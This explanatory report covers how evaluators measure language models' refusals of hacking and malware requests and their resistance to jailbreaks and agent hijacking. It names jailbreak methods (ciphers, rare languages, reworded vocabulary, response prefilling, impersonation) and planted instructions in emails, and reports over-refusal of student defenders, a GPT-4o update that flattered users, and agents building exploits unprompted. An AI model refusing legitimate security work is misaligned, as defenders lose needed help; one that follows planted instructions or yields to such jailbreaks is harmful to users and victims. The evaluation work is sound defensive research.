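# Security evaluation of distilled and open-weight language models against misuse

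## Distilled models, open weights and the safeguards being tested

A security evaluation of a language model measures how much the model would help someone break into computers or write malware, and how hard it is to get that help. Developers run these evaluations before they release a model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also evaluate other organisations' models. Academic groups and security firms test whatever models they can access.

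To interpret a security evaluation, readers need to know what kind of model was tested, because that affects which protections the model has and therefore what the test can find. Some models run only on their developer's servers, with filters and staff who watch for abuse. Open-weight models are files that anyone can download. Some models are also distilled, meaning they gained much of their ability from training on another model's answers.

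### Weights, refusals and jailbreaks

A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple processing units joined by connections. Its *weights* are the numbers that set the strength of each connection, and training adjusts them. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into two main stages. In *pre-training*, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text and other content over weeks or months. In *post-training*, the developer shapes the model's behavior, largely by *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data.

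A *refusal* is a reply that declines a request, such as one for ransomware, on safety grounds. Models learn to refuse mostly in post-training, when the developer fine-tunes the model on examples of good replies or uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's replies and the developer rewards the kind they prefer. This training adjusts the weights until the model is likely to decline requests like those it was trained to refuse. Refusal is therefore a learned tendency rather than a rule written into the program, and it is stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge of how software works.

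A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests may also refuse a legitimate one that resembles them, which evaluators call *over-refusal*. It may also answer a harmful request that looks unlike any it learned to refuse. A *jailbreak* is an input written to exploit this second failure, so that the model answers a request it would otherwise refuse. Known types of jailbreak include writing the request in a cipher, translating it into a language that is rare in the training data, and splitting a harmful task into questions that look innocent individually.

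Developers respond with *adversarial training*, in which they attack their own model and train it to handle the attacks. The method needs examples of the failures it is meant to fix, so attackers with a new idea tend to be ahead of developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a crowd-sourcing effort that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on the leading models of the time. OpenAI now automates part of the search for attacks. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, describes training against attacks that other models wrote.

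### Distillation

*Distillation* means training one model, the *student*, on the outputs of another, the *teacher*, which is usually larger and more capable. A developer sends the teacher many prompts, collects its answers, often with the reasoning that led to them, and fine-tunes the student to produce similar text.

Distillation is attractive because a small student model is cheaper to run than its teacher and can learn much of the teacher's skill for a fraction of the teacher's training cost. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have used it to produce highly capable models from as few as 1,000 examples. Because distillation requires an existing teacher, it spreads capabilities more readily than it advances the state of the art.

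Most distillation is uncontroversial. Leading labs routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes. In the same post, Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models without permission, through more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic also says that models made this way "lack necessary safeguards", but it gives no measurements to support this and has a commercial interest in the matter. Evaluators have to test whether a student model picks up its teacher's refusals along with its skills.

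### Open-weight release

An *open-weight* model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A *closed* model can be used only through an interface that its developer controls. Some developers of closed models offer only a chat application, some let customers' programs send requests, and some let customers fine-tune the model on the developer's machines. People often call downloadable models "open source", but most of their developers withhold the training data and training code.

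Publishing a model's weights is a separate decision from announcing the model. In August 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of its new GLM-5.3 model by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, because it judged the model to be so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Users have good reasons to want the weights, and UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists several. An organisation can run the model privately, so no data goes back to the provider. It can adapt the model to its own work, such as legal drafting or a minority language that commercial services handle badly. It can also build on the model knowing that no provider will alter or retire it. Some safety research, including some of UK AISI's own, is impossible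 without the weights.

Price also draws users to open-weight models. On hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, UK AISI put the cost at $15.17 a task for Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June 2026. For the older Claude Opus 4.5 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, the figures were $12.50 and $0.28. These figures are based on the prices that developers advertise for their own hosted services, so a user who rents or buys hardware will pay a different amount. The gap, which is the same for criminals as for start-ups, is still wide enough to explain much of the demand.

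"Distilled" describes how a developer made a model, and "open-weight" describes who can get hold of it. A model can be one without being the other, though people often treat the two as one group. The small models that leading labs distil for their customers are closed. DeepSeek-R1 is open-weight, and it was the teacher in the best-known case of distillation, in which DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller models on R1's reasoning outputs.

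Anyone can check whether a model is open by trying to download it, but checking whether it is distilled is harder. R1 served as a teacher, but it could also have learned from another model's outputs. Outsiders can settle such a question with confidence only if the developer publishes the training data, as the BigScience project did for its model BLOOM. Researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 may be an illegal distillation of two American closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), and the suggestion remains unproven.

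The distinction matters when comparing scores. An open-weight student might answer more hacking requests than the closed service it learned from because distillation failed to carry over the refusals, or because the student's developer put less effort into refusal training. Or the closed service may have a filter that the student lacks, in which case the two models might behave alike without it.

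### One request, two routes

*Model-level safeguards* are trained into the weights, mainly through refusal training. *System-level safeguards* are protections that a host runs around the model, such as filters, monitoring and account bans. Following one request through both arrangements shows how much depends on system-level safeguards.

A closed, hosted service has several ways to stop a user who asks it to write ransomware. The host may already have checked who the customer is, and it may reserve some abilities for people it has vetted. OpenAI, for example, planned to open GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cybersecurity work first to a group of testers. A *classifier*, a program that sorts text into acceptable and suspect, can block the request before it reaches the model. If the request gets through, the model may refuse it. The layers can also work together, as when OpenAI trained Astra to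 refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. If the model does answer, a second classifier can block the answer before it reaches the user. Monitoring may detect the attempt afterwards, and the user may lose their account. If the user got through with a new trick, the developer can change the model or its filters for every customer at once.

Suppose the same user downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a rented server. The request goes straight to the model, and only refusal training stands to block it. The developer may have published a filter with the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes such tools as trivial for the user to disable. There is no account to ban and no log that anyone else will read. The user can also retrain the model to stop refusing.

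The developer also cannot repair the copy later. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to the closed model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

However, a company can host an open-weight model for its customers with added filters, and those customers then face much the same obstacles as users of a closed service. Test results therefore depend on how the model is accessed as well as on the model itself, and evaluators make different choices. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers with no added filters, as a self-hosting user would, and tested the safeguards of American closed models with their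 public filters on. This comparison fairly reflects what each user would encounter, but it is a poor guide to which developer did better refusal training, because only the closed models had filters. OpenAI, by contrast, leaves out its production filters when it reports how well Astra resists jailbreaks, so its figures describe the model alone and will tend to understate the protection of the full service.

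### Willingness, resistance and capability

Three properties of a model need separate tests, though reports on model security often conflate them. *Willingness* is whether the model helps with harm when simply asked. Evaluators measure it by the *compliance rate*, the share of harmful requests that the model answers as asked. *Resistance* is whether the model's refusals hold when someone tries to defeat them. Evaluators usually measure it by the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which an attack obtains the forbidden behaviour. *Capability* is how much the model can accomplish once it is helping.

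A model that refuses openly malicious requests may not refuse hacking tasks whose purpose is unstated, as CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 show. CAISI gave the model 30 openly malicious requests, and it refused most of them, even under the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. CAISI also ran it as an *agent*, a model that works through many steps with tools such as a terminal, a browser or email, on ten tasks that involved building working attacks on a browser component. These tasks did not state a malicious purpose, and GLM-5.2 never refused. It was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, so it was probably the most capable open-weight model for such work at the time. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has since outperformed it in CAISI's tests.

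Progress on one property does not imply progress on another. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as its most jailbreak-resistant frontier model so far, but Astra is also the first model that OpenAI places at the "Critical" level of its scale for hacking ability. An attacker who does break its refusals therefore gains more than they would from an earlier model.

The properties also distort each other's measurements. A model gets no marks for a test question it refuses, so it looks less able than it is. On one set of 60 questions about hands-on biology, Astra scored 63% as graded and 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. Its real ability lies between those scores, so it could be above or below the 80% that OpenAI uses as its warning line. Conversely, a weak model that agrees to everything will have an alarming compliance rate but may still be of little use to a criminal.

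### Who the attacker is

Every test of safeguards assumes a particular kind of attacker, often implicitly. The most familiar is a user who sends requests to a hosted model through a chat window or a program. This attacker may be patient and inventive but can only write text, and every attempt passes through the host's filters and risks the loss of the account. Tests that use jailbreak prompts fit this attacker best.

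An attacker who holds the weights can try as many prompts as their hardware allows, without being monitored, and can also modify the model. CAISI therefore treats its prompt-based results for open-weight models as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many people lack the skill or motive to modify a model; the concern is about determined attackers. They may also threaten closed models, by studying an open model for weaknesses that similar closed models share.

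In the remaining case, the user is the victim. A third party plants text where the user's agent will read it, and the agent treats the text as an instruction. This is called *agent hijacking* or indirect prompt injection. CAISI tests for it in a simulated office by hiding instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents and checking whether the agent carries out any part of the attacker's task. Ordinary refusal training is of limited help because the planted instruction may ask for something harmless in itself, such as forwarding a file. Such a request is harmful because of who is making it, so the agent has to distinguish its user's instructions from other text it reads.

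Open weights also matter less in this case, because the attacker has no direct access to the model and the person running it wants to keep its protections on. Someone who self-hosts an email assistant does, however, have to supply any filters that a commercial service would have included.

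## Measuring refusal of harmful code and hacking requests

The most direct way to test whether a model will help with an attack is to send it harmful requests and count the refusals, but the result depends heavily on the requests chosen. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, complied with 8% of the hacking requests in one set and 93% of those in another. A refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the requests asked for and how openly they stated a criminal purpose.

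### Building a set of requests

Researchers first choose which harms to cover, then group the requests in different ways. Some group them by type of malware, such as viruses, spyware or ransomware. Others group them by stage of an attack, such as reconnaissance (studying the target), privilege escalation (gaining more control over a machine than its owner allowed) and exfiltration (copying data out). They usually take these stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that real attackers have used. Still others group requests by the attacker's aim, such as stealing information or knocking a service offline.

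Researchers have no agreed scheme for classifying harmful coding requests. In *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, Young and Moody (2026) reviewed 13 public test sets released between 2023 and 2025 and needed 22 categories to cover everything in them. Few of the sets gave much coverage to attacks on firmware, hardware or connected devices, or to supply-chain attacks, in which someone tampers with software before its users install it. A model could therefore do well on most of these sets and still help freely with such attacks.

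Writing test requests by hand gives researchers control over each one but keeps the set small. Language models can produce far more, and they wrote all 12,662 prompts in CySecBench, the largest set in the review. Researchers often compromise by writing a few hundred requests by hand and using templates to create variations of each. The size of such a set can be misleading, because several thousand prompts may contain only a few hundred distinct requests.

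Researchers also have to decide what kind of help to ask for, such as an explanation of how a keylogger records what someone types or a working keylogger. In unpublished tests of 13 coding models, Young and Moody found that the models refused nearly all requests for harmful explanations but fewer of the matching requests for code, even though a user could run the code at once. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points depending on the model. If a test set mixes the two kinds of request, its overall refusal rate depends partly on the proportion of each.

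The way a prompt expresses malicious intent probably affects refusal rates more than any other choice in designing a test. A request can name the crime, describe what the program should do without calling it an attack, offer a cover story such as an authorised security test, or give no purpose. CIRCLE, one of the reviewed sets, tests this directly. Its prompts are designed to make a model run code that exhausts a computer's processor, memory or disk, and each comes in an openly malicious version and a plausibly innocent one. Across the seven commercial models tested, the innocent wording made refusals substantially less common. Refusal rates also differed widely between models, even those from the same company. OpenAI's o4-mini refused 7.1% of the risky requests, while its GPT-4.1 refused only 0.5%.

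### Dual-use requests

Leaving out the purpose makes a request more realistic, but it also makes the right answer unclear. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), a guide from the data and testing company Scale AI, gives the example of a port scanner, a program that finds open entry points on a network. Security teams use it to find entry points they should close, and attackers use it to find a way in. Lukošiūtė and Swanda point to requests for help with wiping a disk beyond recovery, which people do to protect their privacy before selling a computer and attackers do to destroy a victim's data.

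In many dangerous fields, few members of the public need the hazardous details, so a cautious model does little harm by refusing. In security, however, defenders need much the same knowledge as attackers, and they make up most of the people asking. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study from Scale AI's research group, Scale Labs, examined 2,390 real interactions from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an authorised contest for student defenders. The students' tasks included scanning their own systems for weaknesses and taking apart attackers' tools, and a single prompt rarely showed whether the user was attacking or defending. The title refers to the study's finding that models trained to be safe turn away legitimate defenders.

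Test designers can handle the overlap between malicious and legitimate requests in two ways. They can state a criminal purpose in every request, so that nearly everyone agrees the model should refuse, but the test then covers only attackers who reveal their intent. Or they can leave the purpose out, as a sensible attacker would, and accept that some answers counted as failures will be ones a security professional would want. Adding harmless requests that sound suspicious helps, because it exposes models that score well by refusing everything.

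Scale AI rates the request separately from the reply. Graders judge what the user asked for before they read the model's answer, because a dangerous answer can make the same request look more malicious than a harmless answer would. The request's rating then affects how Scale AI judges the reply. Supplying a working scanner is a medium-severity finding if the user wants to check their own code, but a critical finding if the user named a target.

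### RMCBench and CyberSecEval

Chen, Ning and colleagues (2024) built the *RMCBench* prompts from real malware. They collected 392 popular GitHub projects that matched their search terms. ChatGPT-3.5 summarised what the code did, and two of the researchers discarded irrelevant summaries, merged duplicates and edited the rest. This produced 182 requests for new code, of which 80 used an openly malicious word, such as "virus" or "attack", and 102 described a harmful function without one. The team made another 100 prompts by wrapping neutral requests in jailbreak templates from a public website. A further 191 prompts supplied real malicious code and asked the model to fill in a missing part or translate the code into another programming language.

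Eleven models refused an average of 28.71% of requests. They refused 60.80% of requests that contained malicious words but only 28.43% of those that did not. They refused even less often when given code, rejecting 15.36% of completion tasks and 7.29% of translation tasks. The low refusal rate for translation is less serious than it looks, because anyone asking for a translation already has the malware.

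The gap between 60.80% and 28.43% suggests that the models reacted more to vocabulary than to what the code would do. However, the two groups differ in size and were not matched request for request, so some of the gap could come from differences in what they asked for. The jailbreak templates were also less effective than one might expect. Models refused 36.18% of the wrapped requests, a higher rate than for the plain neutral ones. The templates had been public for some time, and some models may have learned to recognise them.

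RMCBench scores are now mainly of historical interest. Llama-2-13B did best, refusing 48.84% of the prompts, and ChatGPT-4 came sixth with 35.73%, but much stronger models have since replaced both. The prompts are also public, so a developer could have trained a newer model on them, deliberately or not. Researchers still reuse them. Saha and colleagues took the 182 requests without jailbreak templates for JAWS-Bench, a 2025 test of coding agents that Young and Moody describe, and gave them to seven models running as agents. The agents accepted 61% on average, and 27% of the attempts produced code that ran from start to finish.

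Meta's CyberSecEval has lasted longer, largely because Meta kept extending it. The first version, *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023), contained 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks, 100 for each of ten ATT&CK categories. Other language models judge whether each reply helps with an attack, and the main score is the share of replies that do. A useless reply therefore counts the same as a refusal.

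In *CyberSecEval 2* (2024), Meta's researchers acknowledged that many prompts in their own test were dual-use and could pass equally well as safe or unsafe. They added a set of borderline but harmless requests to measure over-refusal. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta's Llama 3 models often helped with the attack requests, at about the same rate as comparable models. They refused more often in severe categories such as privilege escalation than in milder ones such as network reconnaissance. This pattern may reflect good judgement as much as weak safeguards, because reconnaissance includes the port scans that network administrators run as part of their jobs.

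Meta's current version, CyberSecEval 4, keeps the attack requests and the over-refusal test, and adds a benchmark for repairing security flaws. Inspect Evals' *CyberSecEval 4*, a 2026 adaptation for UK AISI's evaluation software, Inspect, includes a small trial from April 2026 in which five models were given 23 of the 1,000 attack requests. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the same score, with eight harmful replies each. GPT-5.4 refused nothing, and the grader considered its other 15 replies harmless, whereas Claude refused ten requests and gave five harmless replies. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini also refused nothing, and only one of its replies counted as harmful.

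Twenty-three requests are far too few to rank models, and Inspect Evals ran the trial mainly to check that the software worked. The trial still shows that a model can refuse less often without helping attackers more. A model may answer a suspicious request with general or defensive advice, and a count of refusals would not distinguish that advice from a working attack.

### MalwareBench

In *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) studied how far ordinary jailbreaks weaken refusals of malware requests. Their benchmark, MalwareBench, starts from 320 requests that experts wrote by hand. The requests have six aims: spreading malware, gaining privileged access, stealing information, destroying systems, abusing a machine's resources and knocking services offline. They cover the main desktop and mobile operating systems, and some describe the desired program roughly, others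 in detail. The team rewrote every request with 11 known jailbreak methods to produce 3,520 prompts, then tested 29 models. Most of the models date from 2024, and the best known of the later ones is DeepSeek-R1.

In Li and colleagues' detailed results, the average refusal rate fell from 61% on plain requests to about 53% on jailbreak prompts for the 12 models with results on both. This comparison is rough because the jailbreak figures average the verdicts of three grader models that often disagreed, but it is a better guide to the effect of the attacks than the 21-point drop in the paper's summary, from 60.93% to 39.92%. The detailed results also give overall refusal rates of 61.12% for plain requests and 49.65% for jailbreak prompts, but the first figure covers only 12 models and the second covers all 29.

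Refusal rates also varied widely between models. Without any jailbreak, CodeLlama-70B refused about 90% of the requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 76%, while DeepSeek-R1 refused 54% and Llama-3.3-70B only 25%. CodeLlama-70B and Llama-3.3-70B are both open-weight models from Meta with the same number of parameters, so openness and size cannot explain the gap between them. Li and colleagues suggest that CodeLlama's high refusal rate comes from the safety data used for Llama 2. They also suspect, without direct evidence, that Meta's engineers worried less about a model's own refusals once they could offer a separate filter.

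CodeLlama-70B is a poor model to copy, even though its MalwareBench score makes it look like one of the safest models tested. In Meta's own *CyberSecEval 2* tests, it refused 70% of the harmless borderline requests, which would make it close to useless to a security professional. Several other models refused less than 15%.

Models refused about 71% of requests to knock services offline but only 38% of requests to steal information. Programs that collect information often resemble ordinary software, such as backup or monitoring tools, which may make the harmful ones harder to spot. Models also refused 67% of detailed requests but only 47% of rough ones, perhaps because a longer description reveals more about what the program is for.

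The most effective of the 11 jailbreaks on average replaced the malicious words in a request with harmless ones, and refusals fell to 32%. This agrees with the RMCBench result on vocabulary, and here the original and reworded requests did have the same aim. However, rewording can change the substance of a request. In one published example, the original request is for a script that redirects a network's traffic to malicious websites, and the reworded one mentions only different websites. Network administrators routinely redirect traffic this way, so a model that answers the reworded request has not clearly failed.

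### CAISI's and Scale AI's newer sets

Many cyber tasks have legitimate uses, so CAISI makes the malicious or unauthorised aim of every request in its private set clear. The set has 30 single-message requests, which cover planning attacks, developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) and payloads (the part of an attack that does the damage), sabotage, and evading common defences. CAISI counts how many replies its grader models rate as fully compliant, and separately measures how much relevant detail each reply contains.

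Unlike RMCBench, the set is private, so developers cannot train on its requests. But outsiders also cannot check whether the requests are realistic or whether they would agree with the grading. The set is also small. A model that complied with one such request in ten would have about a 4% chance of refusing all 30, so even a perfect result is consistent with a compliance rate of nearly 10%. The set can show that a model usually refuses openly criminal requests, but not which of two such models refuses more often.

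Scale AI's set is much larger, with 1,849 human-written, single-message prompts. They cover eight kinds of attacker capability, from reconnaissance to data theft, and use 20 tactics for persuading a model to cooperate. In September 2026, Oathout and colleagues ran the set on six models. A grader model marked a reply as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The leading open-weight model's replies were violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model had a rate under 16%, and the two lowest rates were under 1%.

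This is some of the most recent evidence of a gap between open-weight and closed models, and the set is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it. The cause is less clear. Because the prompts include persuasion tactics, the 44% reflects both willingness to help and weak resistance to pressure, so it doesn't measure how often the model answers plain requests. Some closed models' hosts may also run filters that block replies the model would have given. A more capable model can commit more violations because its answers are specific enough to use, but this is unlikely to explain the low scores of the closed frontier models.

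The 44% comes from a single release, so the comparison also does not show how open-weight models perform on average. Scale AI sells this kind of testing to AI developers, which gives it a commercial reason to present the problem as serious. The spread among closed frontier models may be the more interesting result, since the worst model's violation rate could be more than ten times that of the two best.

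### GLM-5.2 in chat and as an agent

All the sets described so far consist mainly of written requests that call for a single reply. An attacker with a capable agent may not need to ask for malware explicitly, because they can give the agent a technical task to carry out. In CAISI's July 2026 tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests but none of the ten agentic tasks.

The ten tasks come from ExploitBench, a public exploit-development benchmark from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. In each task, the agent receives a version of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, with a known security flaw and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. To test the safeguards, CAISI counted how many messages an agent completed before it refused or a filter blocked it, up to a limit of 300. An agent could refuse at any point, including after it had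 begun to take control of the program, but GLM-5.2 did not refuse in any of the tasks.

CAISI concludes that GLM-5.2's safeguards do not fully prevent help with offensive work when the request lacks an overtly malicious framing. That is a fair description, but the two tests differed in more than framing. One set of requests stated a criminal purpose and called for a written reply, while the other stated no such purpose and called for a long series of actions. The technical work also differed. Any of these differences could have contributed to the contrast in results.

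Lukošiūtė and Swanda come closer to isolating the effect of the stated purpose. They wrote 100 requests for help with individual attack techniques, each in two forms. One revealed the attacker's goal, and the other asked for the same help in neutral technical language, as someone might ask a coding assistant. For comparison, they used 40 hacking requests from HarmBench (a general set of harmful requests) and 100 sampled from *CyberSecEval 2*. The table gives the share of requests that each model did not refuse.

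| Model | HarmBench | CyberSecEval 2 | Own requests, purpose revealed | Own requests, neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 50% | 64% | 93% |
| GPT-4 | 13% | 45% | 68% | 99% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34% | 60% | 81% | 90% |

The last two columns are the most useful because they cover the same techniques. Neutral wording raised compliance by 29 points for Claude, 31 for GPT-4 and 9 for Gemini. The neutral versions also included more technical detail, and some had the user pose as a system administrator, so purpose was not the only thing that changed. The first three columns are harder to compare because their requests are for different kinds of help. HarmBench's requests are blunt commands, such as one for instructions on breaking into people's online accounts, and real attackers seldom write like that.

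These models are old, so their exact rates are weak evidence about GLM-5.2 or its competitors. But a neutral question about reading files or fixing a script could still come from almost anyone, which is the reason for the pattern. Lukošiūtė and Swanda conclude that refusals cannot prevent this sort of misuse, because a model strict enough to stop it would often refuse legitimate users.

Working as an agent seems to weaken refusals too. Young and Moody report that, in Saha and colleagues' JAWS-Bench tests, attacks succeeded about 1.6 times as often when a model was placed in an agent setup as when it received plain prompts. It is less clear how the form of a request affects an agent. RMCBench found that models were less likely to refuse when given code than when given a description. But in RedCode, a 2024 benchmark of agents that run risky instructions, agents rejected code more often than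 descriptions in ordinary language. The benchmarks set different tasks, which may fully explain the disagreement, but it is still a reason to avoid any simple rule about which form gets past a model's refusals.

The less favourable of two readings of GLM-5.2's behaviour is that its safeguard depends on wording. The model has learned to refuse when certain phrases appear, and it carries on with equally dangerous work when they are missing. The RMCBench and MalwareBench results make this plausible, since older models often behaved that way. The refusals that student defenders met also make it plausible, because a model that refused requests based on their likely consequences would have less trouble with authorised defensive work.

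The model's compliance may instead reflect a reasonable allowance for security work. Researchers build exploits to prove that a flaw is serious, to test whether a patch works and to persuade a software company to act. The ExploitBench tasks name no victim, and they concern flaws that already have a patch. A model that refused them would be of little use to professional security testers. Allowing such requests carries a risk, because many people are slow to install updates and attackers exploit known flaws in their machines, but a developer could reasonably decide that the benefit to defenders outweighs it.

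CAISI's results fit both readings. Adding a criminal purpose to the same ten tasks would show whether GLM-5.2 still responds to a stated purpose when it works as an agent, but a refusal would be consistent with both readings and so would not distinguish between them. A more informative test would use neutral wording and let the circumstances show the harm. For example, the agent might find partway through a task that the machine belongs to a hospital that never agreed to a test. Stopping would suggest that the agent was weighing the likely harm, while continuing would make the less favourable reading look much stronger. The reverse test would give the agent plainly authorised work described in alarming words, such as analysing a captured virus.

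The distinction makes little practical difference to an attacker, who can get GLM-5.2's help with exploit development without a jailbreak by not mentioning what the exploit is for. The refusal rate on CAISI's 30 requests therefore overstates how much the model's safeguards would hinder a careful attacker, though it may fairly reflect how the model responds to careless ones.

CAISI and UK AISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, which is more capable than GLM-5.2. CAISI reported that Kimi K3's safeguards, like GLM-5.2's, did not stop the model from attempting exploit development or offensive cyber operations. Z.ai set out to strengthen its controls in GLM-5.3, and evaluators will have to test them on agentic tasks as well as openly criminal questions to find out whether they affect this kind of work.

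## Measuring resistance to jailbreaks and agent hijacking

A user who meets a refusal can disguise the request, copy a jailbreak from a public forum or ask again. Evaluators therefore test whether such attacks get past the model's refusals, and report the attack success rate. This rate depends on the model, how many attacks the evaluators try and how they choose which attack to report, so two careful teams could publish 5% and 79% for the same model.

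### Choosing and counting attacks

Suppose a team tries 30 jailbreaks on each of 30 harmful requests, and each jailbreak has a 5% chance of working on any request, independently of the others. All 30 fail on a given request with probability 0.95^30, or about 21%, so the chance that at least one works is about 79%. The team would report a success rate of 5% if it averaged over the jailbreaks, but about 79% if it counted a request as broken when any jailbreak worked.

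Evaluators often report the success rate of the most effective jailbreak for each model. A sensible attacker would make a similar choice. This is also fairer than comparing models on the same jailbreak, because a developer may have trained its model against that one.

However, picking the best attack overstates its success rate. Even if all 30 jailbreaks are equally good, some will do better than others on 30 requests by luck, and the team will pick the luckiest. In this example, each jailbreak's true rate is 5%, but the winner would succeed on four or five of the 30 requests, about 14% on average. The team can avoid this by choosing the jailbreak on one group of requests, a *development set*, and scoring it on a separate group. Luck on the first group does not affect results on the second, so the measured rate falls back to about 5%.

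| What the team reports | Attack success rate in the example |
|---|---|
| Average over all 30 jailbreaks | 5% |
| Best jailbreak, scored on the requests used to choose it | about 14% |
| Best jailbreak, scored on separate requests | about 5% |
| Share of requests on which any jailbreak works | about 79% |

*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the counting method can change a result. The team gave four small open-weight models 100 harmful requests and took the single most likely reply to each. None of the replies was harmful, so the attack success rate was 0% for all four models. The team then put the requests into 18 jailbreak templates, sampled 100 replies for each request-template pair, and counted a request as broken if any of its replies was harmful. The attack success rate rose to 100% for three of the four models.

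With up to 1,800 replies to each request, even a rare failure is likely to turn up, and the test cannot rank three models that all get the maximum score. The 0% from the first test could not rank them either, because all three had refused every request. Kapoor and colleagues also estimated the probability of a harmful reply to the plain request by following each model's most probable continuations and adding up the probabilities of the harmful ones. They estimated 0.211 for Mistral-7B and 0.004 for each of two Qwen models, so Mistral was far more likely to give one.

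### Why attacks overlap

The 79% in the example is correct only if the jailbreaks work independently, which real ones do not. Some requests are easier to get answered than others, perhaps because they are milder. If all 30 jailbreaks worked on the same 5% of requests and no others, the combined success rate would still be 5%. At the other extreme, if 20 jailbreaks each worked on a different 5% of requests, together they would cover all of them.

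In published results, repeated attempts produce at least one success much less often than they would if the attempts were independent. In December 2026 Arena, a company that ranks AI models, released a test of 15 open-weight models running as agents. Arena picked 735 dangerous requests out of 180,000 real conversations, covering cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy, and ran each request five times on every model in a sandbox with no internet connection. The models complied in about 15% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the test. They complied at least once in five tries on 28.8% of requests. If the tries had been independent, each with a 15% chance of success, that figure would have been 56%.

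The success rate against MiniMax's M3.1 Flash, the least cautious model, rose from 44.2% on the first try to 68.3% with repeated tries. If the tries were independent, it would have reached about 95%. Repeating a request helps a user considerably, but many of the first-try failures are on requests that the model refuses nearly every time.

CAISI found a similar pattern when it repeated attacks on an agent. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, describes five malicious tasks on which attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. After 25 attempts at each task, the average rose to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always have succeeded. But success rates differed widely between the tasks, and repeating an attack helps little on a task where it almost never works.

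Different attacks also overlap because many of them exploit the same weakness. A new jailbreak is often an old one with the details changed, so a model that resists the original has a good chance of resisting the new version. Trying 30 attacks from one family may therefore reveal less than trying five unrelated ones, and the number of attacks in a test is a poor measure of its thoroughness. Evaluators also can't calculate the attack success rate over many attempts from the rate on one, so they have to run the repeated attempts and report both figures.

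### DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM under attack

Some published gaps between models are too large for differences in counting to explain. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported results for three DeepSeek models, the most secure of which was R1-0528, an updated version of R1. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

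The announcement has a political purpose as well as a technical one. It quotes the US Commerce Secretary calling reliance on foreign AI dangerous, and it presents the evaluation as a comparison of American AI with an adversary's. That is a reason to seek independent confirmation, and FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, has since tested a later DeepSeek model.

In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) sent DeepSeek-V4-Pro requests for help with cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model refused every direct request. They then tried a publicly available jailbreak, impersonation of an authorised user, and *response prefilling*, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's reply. The public jailbreak succeeded every time, and the other two succeeded 99.6% of the time. Each attack succeeded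 at least 98% of the time in every subject area.

The public jailbreak also took the least work, about 15 minutes of an attacker's time, compared with 45 for the impersonation and 150 for the prefilling. Someone had written it for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared it on social media, and it worked unchanged on V4-Pro. DeepSeek had evidently not trained the new model to resist a known attack on the old one. Struppek and colleagues ran all three attacks through DeepSeek's official hosted service, so any filters there did not stop them either.

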